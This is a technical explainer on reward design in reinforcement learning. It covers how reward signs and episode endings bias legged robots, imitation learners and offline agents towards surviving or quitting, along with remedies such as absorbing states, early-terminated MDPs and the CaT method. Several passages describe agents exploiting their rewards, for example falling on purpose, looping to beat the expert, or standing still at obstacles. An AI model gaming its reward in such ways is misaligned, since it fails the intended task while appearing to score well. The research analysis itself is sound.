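The most direct way to stop a robot from falling on purpose is to make sure that no step gives a negative reward. Rudin and colleagues' legged_gym, a widely copied training program for legged robots, has a setting called only_positive_rewards that replaces any negative total for a step with zero. According to a comment in the code, this "avoids early termination problems". The program adds any separate penalty for falling after the clipping, so that penalty still counts. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config*, the documentation of a derivative program, lists the setting as on by default.

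An example using the paper's reward weights shows why such a setting may be useful. If a robot early in training is supposed to walk forwards at 1 metre per second but instead bounces on the spot with a vertical speed of 0.5, it gets 0.02 for forward speed, 0.5 for not turning, and a penalty of 1 for the vertical motion. Its total is −0.48, leaving aside the smaller terms. In this program a fall onto the robot's body is a true termination, so without clipping, a robot that can only bounce would do better to fall. Clipping raises the reward for bouncing to zero, which removes the advantage of falling.

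The comment describes a problem that engineers expected or ran into, but the paper does not discuss the setting or compare training with and without it. Clipping also gives a robot with a total of −0.48 the same zero reward as one with a total of −5, so that step's reward doesn't favour the less violent movement. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* clips an individual term in a similar way, making its sample reward for energy efficiency zero whenever the robot moves backwards, at any speed.

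Clipping can even favour jerky movement. Suppose a robot earns 1.5 on each of two steps for following its commands, and its movements incur penalties totalling 3. Without clipping, the total reward is zero however the penalties are divided between the steps. With clipping, the total is still zero if the penalties are split evenly, but it rises to 1.5 if the robot makes all its rough movements in one step, because that step's negative reward is raised to zero.

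Designers can avoid negative totals without clipping by building the reward from positive parts. Hämäläinen and colleagues turned each cost $c$ into a reward of $e^{-c}$, which is always between 0 and 1. Ending episodes early then no longer created a false optimum, and nobody had to tune a bonus or a penalty. But when they optimised movement sequences for the pendulum, progress was slower with the converted rewards than with the original costs. The exponential flattens large costs, so a big mistake on a single step matters less, and an agent may do well on some terms while neglecting others.

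*An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) multiplies the parts of the reward instead of adding them. One factor is 1 while the robot stays within set bounds and 0 otherwise, and the other rises from 0 to 1 as the robot uses less energy. Wasting energy shrinks the reward but never makes it negative. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) holds the sign of rewards inferred from human preferences constant for the same reason. However, all-positive rewards can cause survival bias in tasks that the agent should finish.

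Another option is to keep both positive and negative rewards and rebalance them with a larger penalty for falling or a bonus for surviving. This preserves the differences between bad and worse steps, but the designer has to find the right size for the penalty or bonus. In the walker experiment, 0 was too small and 5 was too large, and the best value would probably change with the other rewards. If a robot hesitates at an obstacle, a designer can also add a reward for reaching a location beyond it. *Light-Loco-Parkour* could not use this common remedy because its robot could not track its own position.

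Removing the bonus worked for the random search but not for TD3. The random search was still unreliable. Across 100 runs per task with different random seeds, about 70 percent succeeded on most of the walking tasks but only 20 percent on one. Some humanoids hopped on one leg or walked backwards.

A designer can also leave the rewards unchanged and vary the pose in which each episode starts. Reda and colleagues did this for walkers that got stuck standing. They first used a wider range of starting poses, which made it harder to get by with holding one fixed posture, and returned to the normal starting pose once the walker had learned a basic gait. This adds a stage of training, and the designer has to decide how varied the poses should be and when to switch back.

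## Can the same biases arise when nobody sets the rewards by hand?

Some designers avoid writing a reward function. They have a program infer the rewards from demonstrations, or they train an agent on recordings of earlier behaviour. Inferred rewards can still be positive or negative, so they can act as an unintended survival bonus or step penalty. Training on recordings can bias an agent towards long episodes even when the reward labels are wrong.

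### Rewards from a classifier

In adversarial imitation learning, the designer supplies examples of an expert doing the task. A classifier learns to tell the expert's steps from the learner's, and the learner earns reward for steps that look like the expert's. The classifier and the learner train in alternation, so the classifier keeps adjusting as the learner improves. The best-known version is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016.

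Let $D$ be the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert. Programmers commonly turn it into a reward in one of three ways:

| $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ | $\log D-\log(1-D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | −0.11 | 2.20 |

All three rise with $D$, so they rank steps in the same order by how expert they look, but they differ in sign. The logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so $\log D$ is always negative and $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive. If termination is given a value of zero, the positive form favours long episodes and the negative form favours short ones, regardless of what the expert did.

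The mixed-sign form gives zero reward when the classifier is undecided, but it tends to give negative rewards early in training, when the learner behaves almost randomly and the classifier easily tells it apart from the expert. If $D$ is 0.1 on most steps, the learner loses about 2.2 on each of them and does better by ending the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents trained this way commonly finish episodes early instead of imitating the expert.

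### A loop that beats the expert

Kostrikov and colleagues show the problem with the positive form in a three-state example. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. A learner could instead return from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing.

The expert never steps back, so a fully trained classifier gives that step a $D$ of 0 and a reward of 0. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the learner's, so its $D$ is 1/2 and its reward 0.693. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the learner's, which gives a $D$ of 2/3 and a reward of 1.099. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the two routes are worth

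$$\text{expert: } 0.693 + 0.99 \times 1.099 \approx 1.78$$

$$\text{loop: } 0.693 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.693 + 0.99^3 \times 1.099 \approx 2.44$$

The loop earns more even though the classifier recognises the wrong step perfectly. The lowest reward it can give that step is zero, and the learner then collects another 0.693 for repeating a correct one. In general, the expert's route is better only if

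$$r_{1\to2} < \frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma}\, r_{2\to\text{goal}}$$

For the expert's route to have the higher discounted return at $\gamma = 0.99$, the reward for the first step would have to be about 2 percent of the reward for the last. Here it is 63 percent, and the expert's route has the higher return only when $\gamma$ is below about 0.73.

The classifier would retrain as the learner changed, which would change these numbers but not remove the problem. If the learner copied the expert exactly, $D$ would be 1/2 for both correct steps. The expert's route would then be worth 1.38, and a single loop at least 2.04.

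### Good scores without demonstrations

If the sign of the reward matters this much, an agent might do well without learning anything from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forwards without falling. They replaced the classifier with a constant output of 0.5, so every step gave the same positive reward. The agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. It also beat behavioural cloning, which trains a policy on demonstrations to copy the expert's action in each state.

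Hopper's own reward function includes a survival bonus of 1 point per step, so an agent that stood still for a full episode of 1,000 steps would score about 1,000 points. A moderately good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence of imitation.

Jena and colleagues ran the opposite control, with a constant reward of $\log 0.5$ (about −0.69) on every step. In an empty room where only reaching the goal ended the episode, the agents reached it in every test run, again without demonstrations.

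The paired tasks in *DERAIL* can detect either bias. EarlyTerm+ gives +1 on every step, so the agent should keep the episode going, while EarlyTerm− gives −1, so it should stop. Freire and colleagues trained each algorithm 15 times on demonstrations from an optimal expert, with episodes of at most 10 steps. The GAIL implementations in the Stable Baselines and imitation libraries matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A third GAIL implementation, by Justin Fu, did the reverse. A researcher who tested only one of the tasks could therefore mistake the bias for skill.

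They also tested a program that infers rewards from comparisons between pairs of short recordings. Some runs matched the expert and others did no better than chance. The recordings in each pair were the same length, and in these tasks all recordings of equal length have the same total reward, so comparing them gave no information about whether to continue. The reward function therefore kept its random initial values, which could favour either choice.

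### Learning what an ending is worth

Kostrikov and colleagues correct the bias by learning a reward for the absorbing state that follows a termination. They add this state to the end of both the expert's and the learner's episodes, with an extra input that marks it as absorbing. The classifier then scores it like any other state. The absorbing state earns a high reward if the expert's episodes end at the goal while the learner's run on, because the classifier associates it with the expert. It earns a low reward if the expert stays upright while the learner keeps falling.

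If the last ordinary step gives $r_T$ and the absorbing state gives $r_{\text{end}}$ on every step after it, the return from that last step is

$$r_T + \gamma r_{\text{end}} + \gamma^2 r_{\text{end}} + \dots$$

With this change, a classifier that always outputs 0.5 no longer creates a survival bonus. Every step has a reward of 0.69, both before and after the episode ends, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ every policy has a value of about 69. The terms after $r_T$ add up to $\gamma r_{\text{end}}/(1-\gamma)$, but using this formula directly made training much less stable, so the program estimates the value by bootstrapping.

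The test used a simulated robot arm with three blocks on a table. In one task the arm had to reach a chosen block as quickly as possible, and in another it had to push one block next to another. People recorded demonstrations with a virtual-reality headset and hand controller. With the positive reward and no absorbing-state reward, the agent failed completely despite 600 demonstrations. With the repair, it learned quickly. This is good evidence for the repair in tasks the agent should finish, but the experiment only compared carrying on with ending in success.

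### When episodes can end in more than one way

Jena and colleagues argue that a single absorbing state is too coarse when both success and failure end the episode. The expert's episodes end too, so the classifier may reward the absorbing state however the learner got there. They propose using the mixed-sign reward instead, which they call neutral. Their argument assumes a perfect classifier that gives $R$ for a correct step and $-R$ for a wrong one. One step from the goal, finishing is worth $R$. Looping forever is worth

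$$-R + \gamma R - \gamma^2 R + \dots = \frac{-R}{1+\gamma}$$

which is negative for every $\gamma$. Ending the episode with a wrong step gives $-R$, so that is no better than finishing either.

They compared the rewards on five grid tasks. In Empty, the agent walks to a goal, and in DoorKey, it must first fetch a key. Only success ends the episode in these two tasks. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door before the blue one, but opening the blue one ends the episode whether or not the agent has opened the red one. In DistShift, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or enters lava. The table gives the percentage of test runs that succeeded.

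| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative | 100 | 100 | 93 | 83 | 85 |
| Learned for absorbing state | 100 | 83 | 26 | 70 | 76 |
| Mixed-sign | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 | 97 |

Agents trained with the positive reward failed almost everywhere, and their episodes ran to the time limit. The absorbing-state method opened the red door in 26 percent of runs, about the rate expected from choosing a door at random. Jena and colleagues had rewritten that method to use a different learning algorithm, so the rewrite may explain part of its poor performance. The advantage of the mixed-sign reward over the negative one is also uncertain, because each figure comes from 60 test runs across three trained agents, and the gap in GoToDoor is two runs.

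Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Wang suggests that survival bias may be less widespread than people had supposed, and that the bias from penalties is much more common. On Hopper, where 0 is failure and 1 is expert level, agents trained with the mixed-sign reward scored −0.004 and those trained with the positive reward scored 1.007. Two other walking tasks gave similar results. On HalfCheetah, a running task whose episodes all have the same length, agents scored about 1.1 with the mixed-sign, positive and negative rewards alike.

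The choice of tasks explains much of this disagreement. Hopper's episodes end early only when something goes wrong, so a tendency to prolong them helps the agent. In Jena and colleagues' tasks, the agent has to end the episode to succeed, so the same tendency makes it fail. Wang's results therefore show that survival bias often does no harm in walking tasks, but not that the bias is rare.

A positive reward can be too high even in walking tasks. Wang also tried $e^D$, which gives at least 1 per step, even when the classifier assigns zero probability to the step being the expert's. It scored 0.562 on Hopper and failed on Ant, a four-legged walker. The learning algorithm also mattered. On a two-legged walking task, the mixed-sign reward did poorly with PPO but very well with TD3.

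A much larger experiment supports the explanation based on reward signs. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks while varying over 50 design choices. In five of the tasks, episodes end early if the robot falls or drops a pen, so better behaviour leads to longer episodes. On these five, the positive reward did much better than the others, but its advantage disappeared when an absorbing state was added. Orsini and colleagues conclude that much of the learning had come from the bias rather than from imitation.

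With the absorbing state in place, the mixed-sign reward worked best on demonstrations from trained agents, and the positive reward worked best on demonstrations from people. The experiment doesn't settle Jena and colleagues' objection, because episodes in those five tasks end early only when the agent fails.

### Choosing the sign again

Researchers still run into these biases, and some now correct them by shifting the learned reward. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) trains simulated drivers with the mixed-sign reward and ends the episode when a driver collides or leaves the road. As the classifier got better at recognising simulated drivers, their rewards became more negative, which weakened their incentive to avoid crashing. The paper's fix is to measure the average reward in each round of training and add the constant needed to bring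 it to a chosen target, so that the incentive to survive no longer depends on the classifier's accuracy.

*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) describes the opposite correction for robots that handle objects. Success ends the episode in these tasks, so positive learned rewards encourage the robot to stay active and never complete the task. The method puts an upper bound on the learned reward and subtracts that bound from each reward, so that every reward is negative.

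The two repairs shift the reward in opposite directions, so a designer has to know whether endings in the task are mostly good or bad. The learned reward was meant to supply that information, among other things. A downward shift would also be risky for a robot that could end the episode by dropping the object.

A related error can occur when the learner doesn't use a reward function. In contrastive reinforcement learning, an agent learns which future states tend to follow from its actions, then picks actions that lead towards a goal. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) finds that this method systematically overestimates values when failures end episodes. The agent learns how often different future states occur relative to one another, but not how much longer the episode is likely to last.

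For example, if a robot will fall after 10 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, only $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 10 percent, of its discounted future comes before the fall. A learner that uses only proportions within that 10 percent can rate the robot as highly as a safe one. The correction weights the estimates by the share of the discounted future that comes before the failure, using only a one-bit signal that a failure occurred. It improved both survival and goal-reaching in navigation and walking tasks.

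### Learning from recordings

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recordings. Because the agent can't act in the environment during training, it can't discover that it has overrated an action missing from the recordings. Many algorithms therefore use pessimism, assigning low values to actions that the data cover poorly or not at all.

Pessimism also affects actions that the data cover. Bootstrapping makes an action's value depend on what comes next, so an action gets a low value if the recordings stop soon after it. The agent therefore favours actions after which the recordings continue. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) calls this tendency a survival instinct. The term describes how the value estimates keep the agent within its data, not a wish to stay alive.

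A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm provably solves a constrained MDP approximately, even if its designer specified no constraint. It maximises whatever rewards the data contain, subject to a cost limit of zero, where each step outside the data has a cost of 1 and each step inside has a cost of 0. If the recordings of bad behaviour all stop early, an agent can stay inside the data for a long time only by behaving well.

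In Li and colleagues' illustration, an agent on a grid should reach a key and avoid lava. Each recorded episode ends if the agent touches lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. They trained a pessimistic algorithm with three wrong rewards: zero everywhere, random numbers, and the true reward with its sign reversed. All three produced the same policy, which reached the key. An agent that copied the recorded actions failed.

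### Hopping on the wrong rewards

Li and colleagues then tested five algorithms on standard benchmarks, training about 16,000 agents. The table shows results for ATAC, a pessimistic algorithm, on two sets of Hopper recordings, one from a partly trained policy and one from a random policy. Scores run from 0 for random behaviour to 100 for an expert, and episodes last at most 1,000 steps.

| Training reward | Partly trained: steps | Partly trained: score | Random: steps | Random: score |
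|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (recorded behaviour) | 457 | 44.3 | 22 | 1.2 |
| True | 808 | 84.8 | 79 | 5.6 |
| True, falls removed | 840 | 88.1 | 567 | 18.8 |
| Zero, falls removed | 1,000 | 94.0 | 714 | 22.6 |
| Random, falls removed | 999 | 92.3 | 553 | 18.4 |
| Negated, falls removed | 998 | 91.5 | 959 | 30.5 |

The negated reward penalises the hopper for staying up and for moving forwards, so an agent learning by trial and error would have good reason to fall at once. An agent trained with this reward on recordings from the partly trained policy instead stayed up for almost the whole episode and outscored the agent trained on the true reward. The score in those recordings rises almost in proportion to episode length, so staying close to the recorded behaviour also meant hopping forwards. The agent trained on the random policy's recordings learned to stay up but not to hop well.

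Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted every step on which the hopper fell. If they had kept those steps and marked them as terminations, the learner would have counted no reward after a fall, leaving no unknown future to value pessimistically. With negated rewards, falling would even have looked attractive, because it stops the penalties. The survival instinct therefore depends on both where the recordings stop and how they represent endings.

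Deleting the falls also complicates the comparison with the true reward, so Li and colleagues repeated the true-reward training with the falls removed. This made little difference on the partly trained policy's recordings, but it raised the average episode on the random policy's recordings from 79 steps to 567, so much of the apparent advantage of wrong rewards there came from the deletion. Two other algorithms did worse without the falls. One of them, CQL, dropped from 85.0 to 46.3 on the partly trained policy's recordings, possibly because learning became less stable. The results don't include wrong rewards with the falls left in, which would have been the most direct test of the role of endings.

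### Where the effect fails

HalfCheetah is the clearest counterexample, because all its recordings last 1,000 steps and none stop early for bad behaviour. On recordings that mix expert and mediocre running, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward, 46.4 with zero rewards and 41.0 with negated ones. Copying the recorded actions scored 67.9.

Varied recordings also weaken the effect, because they contain many ways to keep going. On Hopper recordings from many stages of training, ATAC with negated rewards stayed up for about 910 steps but scored 48.1, compared with 101.5 with the true reward. Not every offline algorithm shows the effect. On recordings of a partly trained two-legged walker, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward but 2.0 with zero rewards.

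*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) fits this pattern, although it studies a different problem. It trains programs to schedule jobs on machines using recordings of random schedules, all of the same length. The variety in the random schedules helped, but this advantage shrank or reversed when the recordings were incomplete or the reward didn't match the goal of finishing all jobs quickly.

The effect can also help an agent finish a task. Li and colleagues trained simulated robot arms on jobs such as inserting a peg, using recordings that ended at success or timed out after 500 steps. The successful recordings are shorter, but ending at success counts as entering a goal state that lasts forever, while a timeout leaves the future unknown, so a pessimistic algorithm favours success. An agent that copied the recordings inserted the peg in 58 percent of tests, while one trained using ATAC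 with negated rewards did so in 92 percent. In the original version of these tasks, success does not end the episode, so all recordings have the same length and this advantage generally disappears.

Li and colleagues also tried using the effect to make agents safer. They took recordings from 16 simulated driving and navigation tasks, deleted every step that had a safety cost, and ran ATAC on the rest without giving it a cost limit. The resulting agents stayed within the benchmark's limit on nine tasks. On the four tasks that involved driving in circles, their costs were about three to six times the limit.

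## Can ending the episode at a violation replace an explicit safety constraint?

A constrained MDP keeps reward and cost in separate sums, but most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number. Specialised algorithms can handle both sums, but they are harder to build and tune than ordinary ones. A Lagrangian method, for example, subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight during training, depending on whether the policy exceeds the cost limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) changes the policy in small steps, each time looking for the best change that keeps the estimated cost within the limit. Sun and colleagues propose dropping the constraint and ending the episode as soon as the agent exceeds its cost limit. Any ordinary algorithm can then work on the problem, and under certain assumptions the best policy stays the same.

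### From a cost limit to an ending

Sun and colleagues call the new problem an early-terminated MDP, or ET-MDP. To build it, they add an absorbing state $s_e$ to the constrained MDP, which stands for the time after a violation. They also give each state a running total of the cost so far,

$$b_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} c_\tau$$

because whether the next mishap ends the episode depends on how much cost the agent has already run up. While $b_t$ is at or below the limit $C$, the agent moves as before. Once the total exceeds $C$, the agent goes to $s_e$ whatever it does. The reward changes at the same point:

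$$r'(s,b,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if } b \le C \\ r_e & \text{if } b > C \end{cases}$$

The designer chooses the terminal reward $r_e$. Read literally, the formula adds $r_e$ at every remaining step, but the proof and the training program both add it once.

If the limit is zero, the first violation ends the episode, so the agent doesn't need the running total. For the robot beside the stairwell, the ET-MDP is then just the original task with $r_e$ as the reward for falling.

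### Why the best policy stays the same

The proof sorts policies into those that keep within the limit and those that don't. A policy that keeps within it never triggers the ending, so it earns the same total in both problems. A policy that exceeds the limit earns its ordinary rewards up to some step $h$ and then receives $r_e$. If $\Pi^c$ is the set of policies that keep within the limit, the best value in the ET-MDP is

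$$V^*_{ET} = \max\Big\{\max_{\pi \in \Pi^c} \sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t,\ \ \max_{\pi \notin \Pi^c} \Big(\sum_{t=1}^{h} r_t + r_e\Big)\Big\}$$

Lowering $r_e$ lowers the second term and does not change the first. If $r_e$ is low enough, every policy that breaks the limit does worse than the best policy that stays within it, and the two problems have the same solution. The required value of $r_e$ depends on the size of the rewards and the length of the episode.

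This argument holds only if at least one policy stays within the limit. Otherwise, every policy's total includes the same $r_e$, so $r_e$ doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses, and it collects as much reward as it can before the violation.

The proof also assumes that the world is deterministic, so a given policy either breaks the limit or doesn't. When outcomes are random, a limit on each episode differs from a limit on the average. With an average limit of 0.05, the stairwell robot can still take the direct route in about half its runs, which gives a value of 6.25. In the ET-MDP, a single slide counts as 1 against the limit and exceeds it at once, so a low enough $r_e$ forces the detour on every run, with a value of 5.90. A designer may well prefer the stricter rule for stairs, but it solves a different problem. If every route carried some risk of a slide, a very low $r_e$ would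 make the robot minimise that risk regardless of everything else.

### A maze with lava

Sun and colleagues tested the method in a square maze 16 units wide. The agent starts in the centre and has 32 steps to reach a target on the right-hand edge. It receives a reward of 30 for each step it spends at the target and −0.1 for every other step. Touching lava ends the episode.

The target is so valuable that the optimal policy goes there even if $r_e$ is zero, but an agent that has never reached the target has no evidence of this. Without discounting, it collects $32 \times -0.1 = -3.2$ if it avoids the lava for the whole episode. If it can step into lava on its first move, it collects $-0.1 + r_e$, which is better unless $r_e$ is below −3.1. The experimenters used −10, but a terminal reward of −1 would also satisfy the theorem in this maze and still teach an inexperienced agent to end its episodes.

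The table shows how often each method succeeded in an easy and a hard version of the maze. PPO-Lagrangian is a Lagrangian method built on PPO.

| Method | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ET-MDP, with Sun and colleagues' learner | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| CPO | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| TD3 | 2/10 | 2/10 |

The gap is large, but early termination may not explain all of it. The winning agent also used a different learning algorithm from CPO and PPO-Lagrangian and, unlike plain TD3, it had a memory of its recent steps.

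### What early endings save

Sun and colleagues also calculate how much training an agent saves by not exploring forbidden states. Their result covers deterministic tasks with a finite set of states, where the agent cannot leave the forbidden states once it enters them. The ET-MDP merges all the forbidden states into one. They measure learning by regret, the reward a learner misses during training compared with the best policy. In the worst case, regret grows in proportion to the number of states. With $|S|$ states in total and $|S_c|$ forbidden ones, the worst case for the constrained MDP exceeds the worst case for the ET-MDP by a factor of at least

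$$\frac{|S|}{|S| - |S_c| + 1}$$

If 40 of 100 squares are lava, the factor is 100/61, or about 1.6, not counting the steps saved by shorter episodes. However, the worst case for the constrained MDP is a task whose constraint rules nothing out, so the ratio compares different tasks, and a designer can't use it to predict the saving on a particular one.

Ending episodes early can help even when the constraint doesn't change the best policy. Sun and colleagues call a constraint loose if the best unconstrained policy already satisfies it, and tight if it doesn't. Avoiding the stairwell is a tight constraint at $\gamma = 0.9$, where the direct route is optimal, and a loose one without discounting, where the detour is better anyway. Staying upright is a loose constraint for a robot that should run as fast as possible. In experiments with three simulated walkers, trained without their survival bonus,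 agents learned to walk when a fall ended the episode, but none did when the episode continued after a fall.

Some tasks permit a limited amount of cost. In one benchmark, a simulated car may incur a cost of up to 50 per episode while it drives to a series of goals. To use such a budget well, the agent has to observe how much budget and time it has left. Sun and colleagues instead set the limit to zero and ended the episode at the first cost. On the car task, this led to lower cost and higher reward than tracking the budget.

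Ending the episode at the first violation fails if the agent must use some of its safety budget to do the task. One counterexample is an agent surrounded by a ring of unsafe ground, with a budget that allows it to cross once. If the first step onto the ring ends the episode, the agent never learns what to do on the other side.

### Seeing too little of the map

Ending episodes early also limits what the agent experiences, a problem that Sun and colleagues call limited state visitation. When they compared agents moving at random around a map with lava, an agent whose episodes ended at the lava covered a smaller area than one that could ignore it. If each random move has a 10 percent chance of touching lava, only 3 percent of episodes last 32 steps, so the agent gets almost no practice in the far parts of the map.

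One remedy is to give the learner a short memory. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, summarises the last few states, actions and rewards. The networks that choose actions and estimate values receive this summary as an extra input. The design comes from meta-learning, where it helps one policy adapt to many tasks. Here, each starting position is treated as a separate task. In a maze where every episode started in the centre, the version with memory did much better than plain TD3.

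It is less clear why the memory helped in the maze. The agent only needs to know its position there, so Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to better generalisation from familiar squares to unfamiliar ones. But the memory also helped on 13 of 16 standard control tasks, so part of the gain in the maze may come from the agent learning better in general.

### Sixty constraints at once

A legged robot has many more limits than an agent in a maze. In *CaT* (Constraints as Terminations), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, with more than 60 constraint terms. For example, no joint should apply a torque above 3 newton-metres or turn faster than 16 radians per second, and the knees and body should not hit anything. An untrained robot breaks at least one limit almost all the time. Even if it stayed within each of 60 limits on 95 percent of steps,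 independently of the others, it would stay within all of them on only about 5 percent of steps.

When Chane-Sane and colleagues cut off the reward at every violation, as in an ET-MDP, the robot received no reward and never learned to walk. They suggest that constant violations early in training left the learner without useful feedback. In their method, a termination stops the reward but does not reset the simulation, so the robot kept moving and could experience states beyond its limits. Limited state visitation is therefore not the likely cause. But the robot received zero reward whether it exceeded a limit by a little or a lot, so it couldn't learn which movements were less bad.

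Their test used PPO without the memory network and gave a reward of zero at a violation instead of a negative terminal reward. It therefore does not show that Sun and colleagues' own program would fail on this robot.

### Termination by degrees

The alternative in *CaT* is to make termination a probability that grows with the size of the violation. For each step, the program calculates

$$\delta = \max_i\ p_i^{\max}\ \text{clip}\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

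Here $c_i^+$ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit $i$, or zero if it keeps within it. Clipping holds the fraction between 0 and 1. The scale $c_i^{\max}$ follows the largest recent violation of the same limit. After each batch of training data, it becomes

$$c_i^{\max} \leftarrow \tau\, c_i^{\max} + (1-\tau)\max_{\text{batch}} c_i^+$$

where $\tau$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the scale changes. Dividing by this scale lets the program compare torques with speeds and forces. As the robot improves, the scale shrinks, so small violations continue to matter.

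The ceiling $p_i^{\max}$ is the highest termination probability that violating constraint $i$ can produce. Chane-Sane and colleagues set it to 1 for hard constraints, such as knee or body collisions. For the others, called soft constraints, they raise it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so the robot can explore more freely at first.

The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(\prod_{k=0}^{t} (1-\delta_k)\right) r_t\right]$$

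The product is the probability that the episode has survived up to step $t$. In terms of the one-step learning target, this means

$$y = (1-\delta)\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,]$$

This is the ordinary target when $\delta = 0$. When $\delta = 1$, the target is zero, so the robot loses even the current step's reward, which it would keep under the usual terminal formula $y = r$.

Suppose a knee applies 4 newton-metres, which is 1 above the limit, and the scale for torque is 2. With a ceiling of 0.25, $\delta$ is 0.125. If the robot earns 1 per step and commits this violation on every step, its return at $\gamma = 0.99$ is

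$$\frac{1-\delta}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)} = \frac{0.875}{0.13375} \approx 6.5$$

A robot with no violations would get a return of 100. If the robot halves its violation while the scale stays the same, its return doubles to about 13, so the learner is rewarded for improving long before it satisfies the constraint. If every violation ended the episode with certainty, the original violation and the halved one would both give a return of zero.

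The method needs only a few extra lines of code. After the simulator produces a batch of data, the program calculates the termination probability $\delta$ for each step and multiplies the reward by $1-\delta$. It then replaces the usual zero-or-one end-of-episode marker with $\delta$ and runs PPO as normal. Because the program uses $\delta$ directly instead of drawing a random number to decide whether to terminate, the simulated robot keeps walking after a violation and can learn how to get back within its limits.

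### Results in simulation

Chane-Sane and colleagues compared four methods on flat ground, with four training runs each. The last column gives the share of time when at least one joint exceeded its torque limit.

| Method | Total reward | Time over torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Certain termination, as in an ET-MDP | 0 | – |
| CaT with a ceiling of 1 for every constraint | 0 | – |
| N-P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
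| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |

The second row suggests that grading the violations isn't enough. With so many constraints, an untrained robot probably has at least one violation near the top of its scale on most steps. If the ceiling is 1, that violation alone removes nearly all the reward.

N-P3O, an explicit-constraint method, adds a penalty to the policy update for each cost that exceeds its limit. Chane-Sane and colleagues assembled it themselves from published techniques, and they had to turn two of the constraints into rewards before it would learn reliably. The comparison is encouraging for CaT, but it doesn't show which approach is better when experts tune both.

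Explicit constraints can work on legged robots. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) trained controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot with more than ten constraints. They add a logarithmic barrier to the objective, which becomes steeper as a policy approaches a limit. An untrained policy may start beyond its limits, where the logarithm is undefined, so their algorithm adapts the limits to the policy's current performance and guides it towards the real ones. CaT has the same difficulty at the start of training and also solves it by being lenient at first. Their method must estimate future constraint costs as well as future rewards, whereas CaT needs only the ordinary value function.

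### Stairs, slopes and a high platform

Chane-Sane and colleagues then ran their policies on the real Solo-12, using motion-capture cameras to work out the shape of the ground around it. One version of CaT rewarded the robot for matching a commanded speed, and the other made matching that speed a constraint. Each success rate below comes from 40 attempts, ten with each of four trained policies. The torque columns again give the share of time over the limit.

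| Obstacle | Speed as reward: success | Torque | Speed as constraint: success | Torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, facing forwards | 100% | 0.08% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% | 0.3% | 85% | 1.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 0.3% | 95% | 1.2% |
| Platform as high as the robot's body | 77.5% | 1.1% | 85% | 3.4% |

The first version often would not climb the stairs sideways, where its map of the ground shows less of what is ahead. It behaved like the robots that stopped in front of hard obstacles to protect their future rewards. Standing still earns little reward, but it keeps the robot within the limits. In the second version, standing still when the robot should be moving is a violation, so it reduces all later rewards.

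Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect that the second version explored more unsafe behaviour to keep up its speed, which would also explain the higher torques. Another possible reason is that only the largest violation counts towards $\delta$, so a robot already far below its commanded speed can exceed a torque limit by a smaller proportion without raising $\delta$.

Constraints can also rule out movements that the robot needs. Both versions applied style rules, such as keeping the body level, only on flat ground. A third version applied them everywhere and succeeded in just 34 percent of attempts, because a robot can't climb a platform without tilting. *LoComposition* (2026), a method for training four-legged robots on rough terrain, uses constraints only for operating limits and relies on an energy term in the training objective to produce an efficient gait.

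### When certain endings are enough

Certain termination can work with many conditions if the agent starts out satisfying them. In *Reference-Free Humanoid Skateboarding via Termination-Shaped Reinforcement Learning*, Soenessardien, Przystupa and Luck (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to keep one foot on a roller board and push with the other. The episode ends if the planted foot slips more than 5 centimetres, if both feet are on the board, if the body twists too far, or if the robot violates any of several other conditions. Every episode starts in a valid pose, and training starts from a policy that can already walk. The robot can therefore earn some reward before its first violation, which Solo-12 could hardly do under certain termination.

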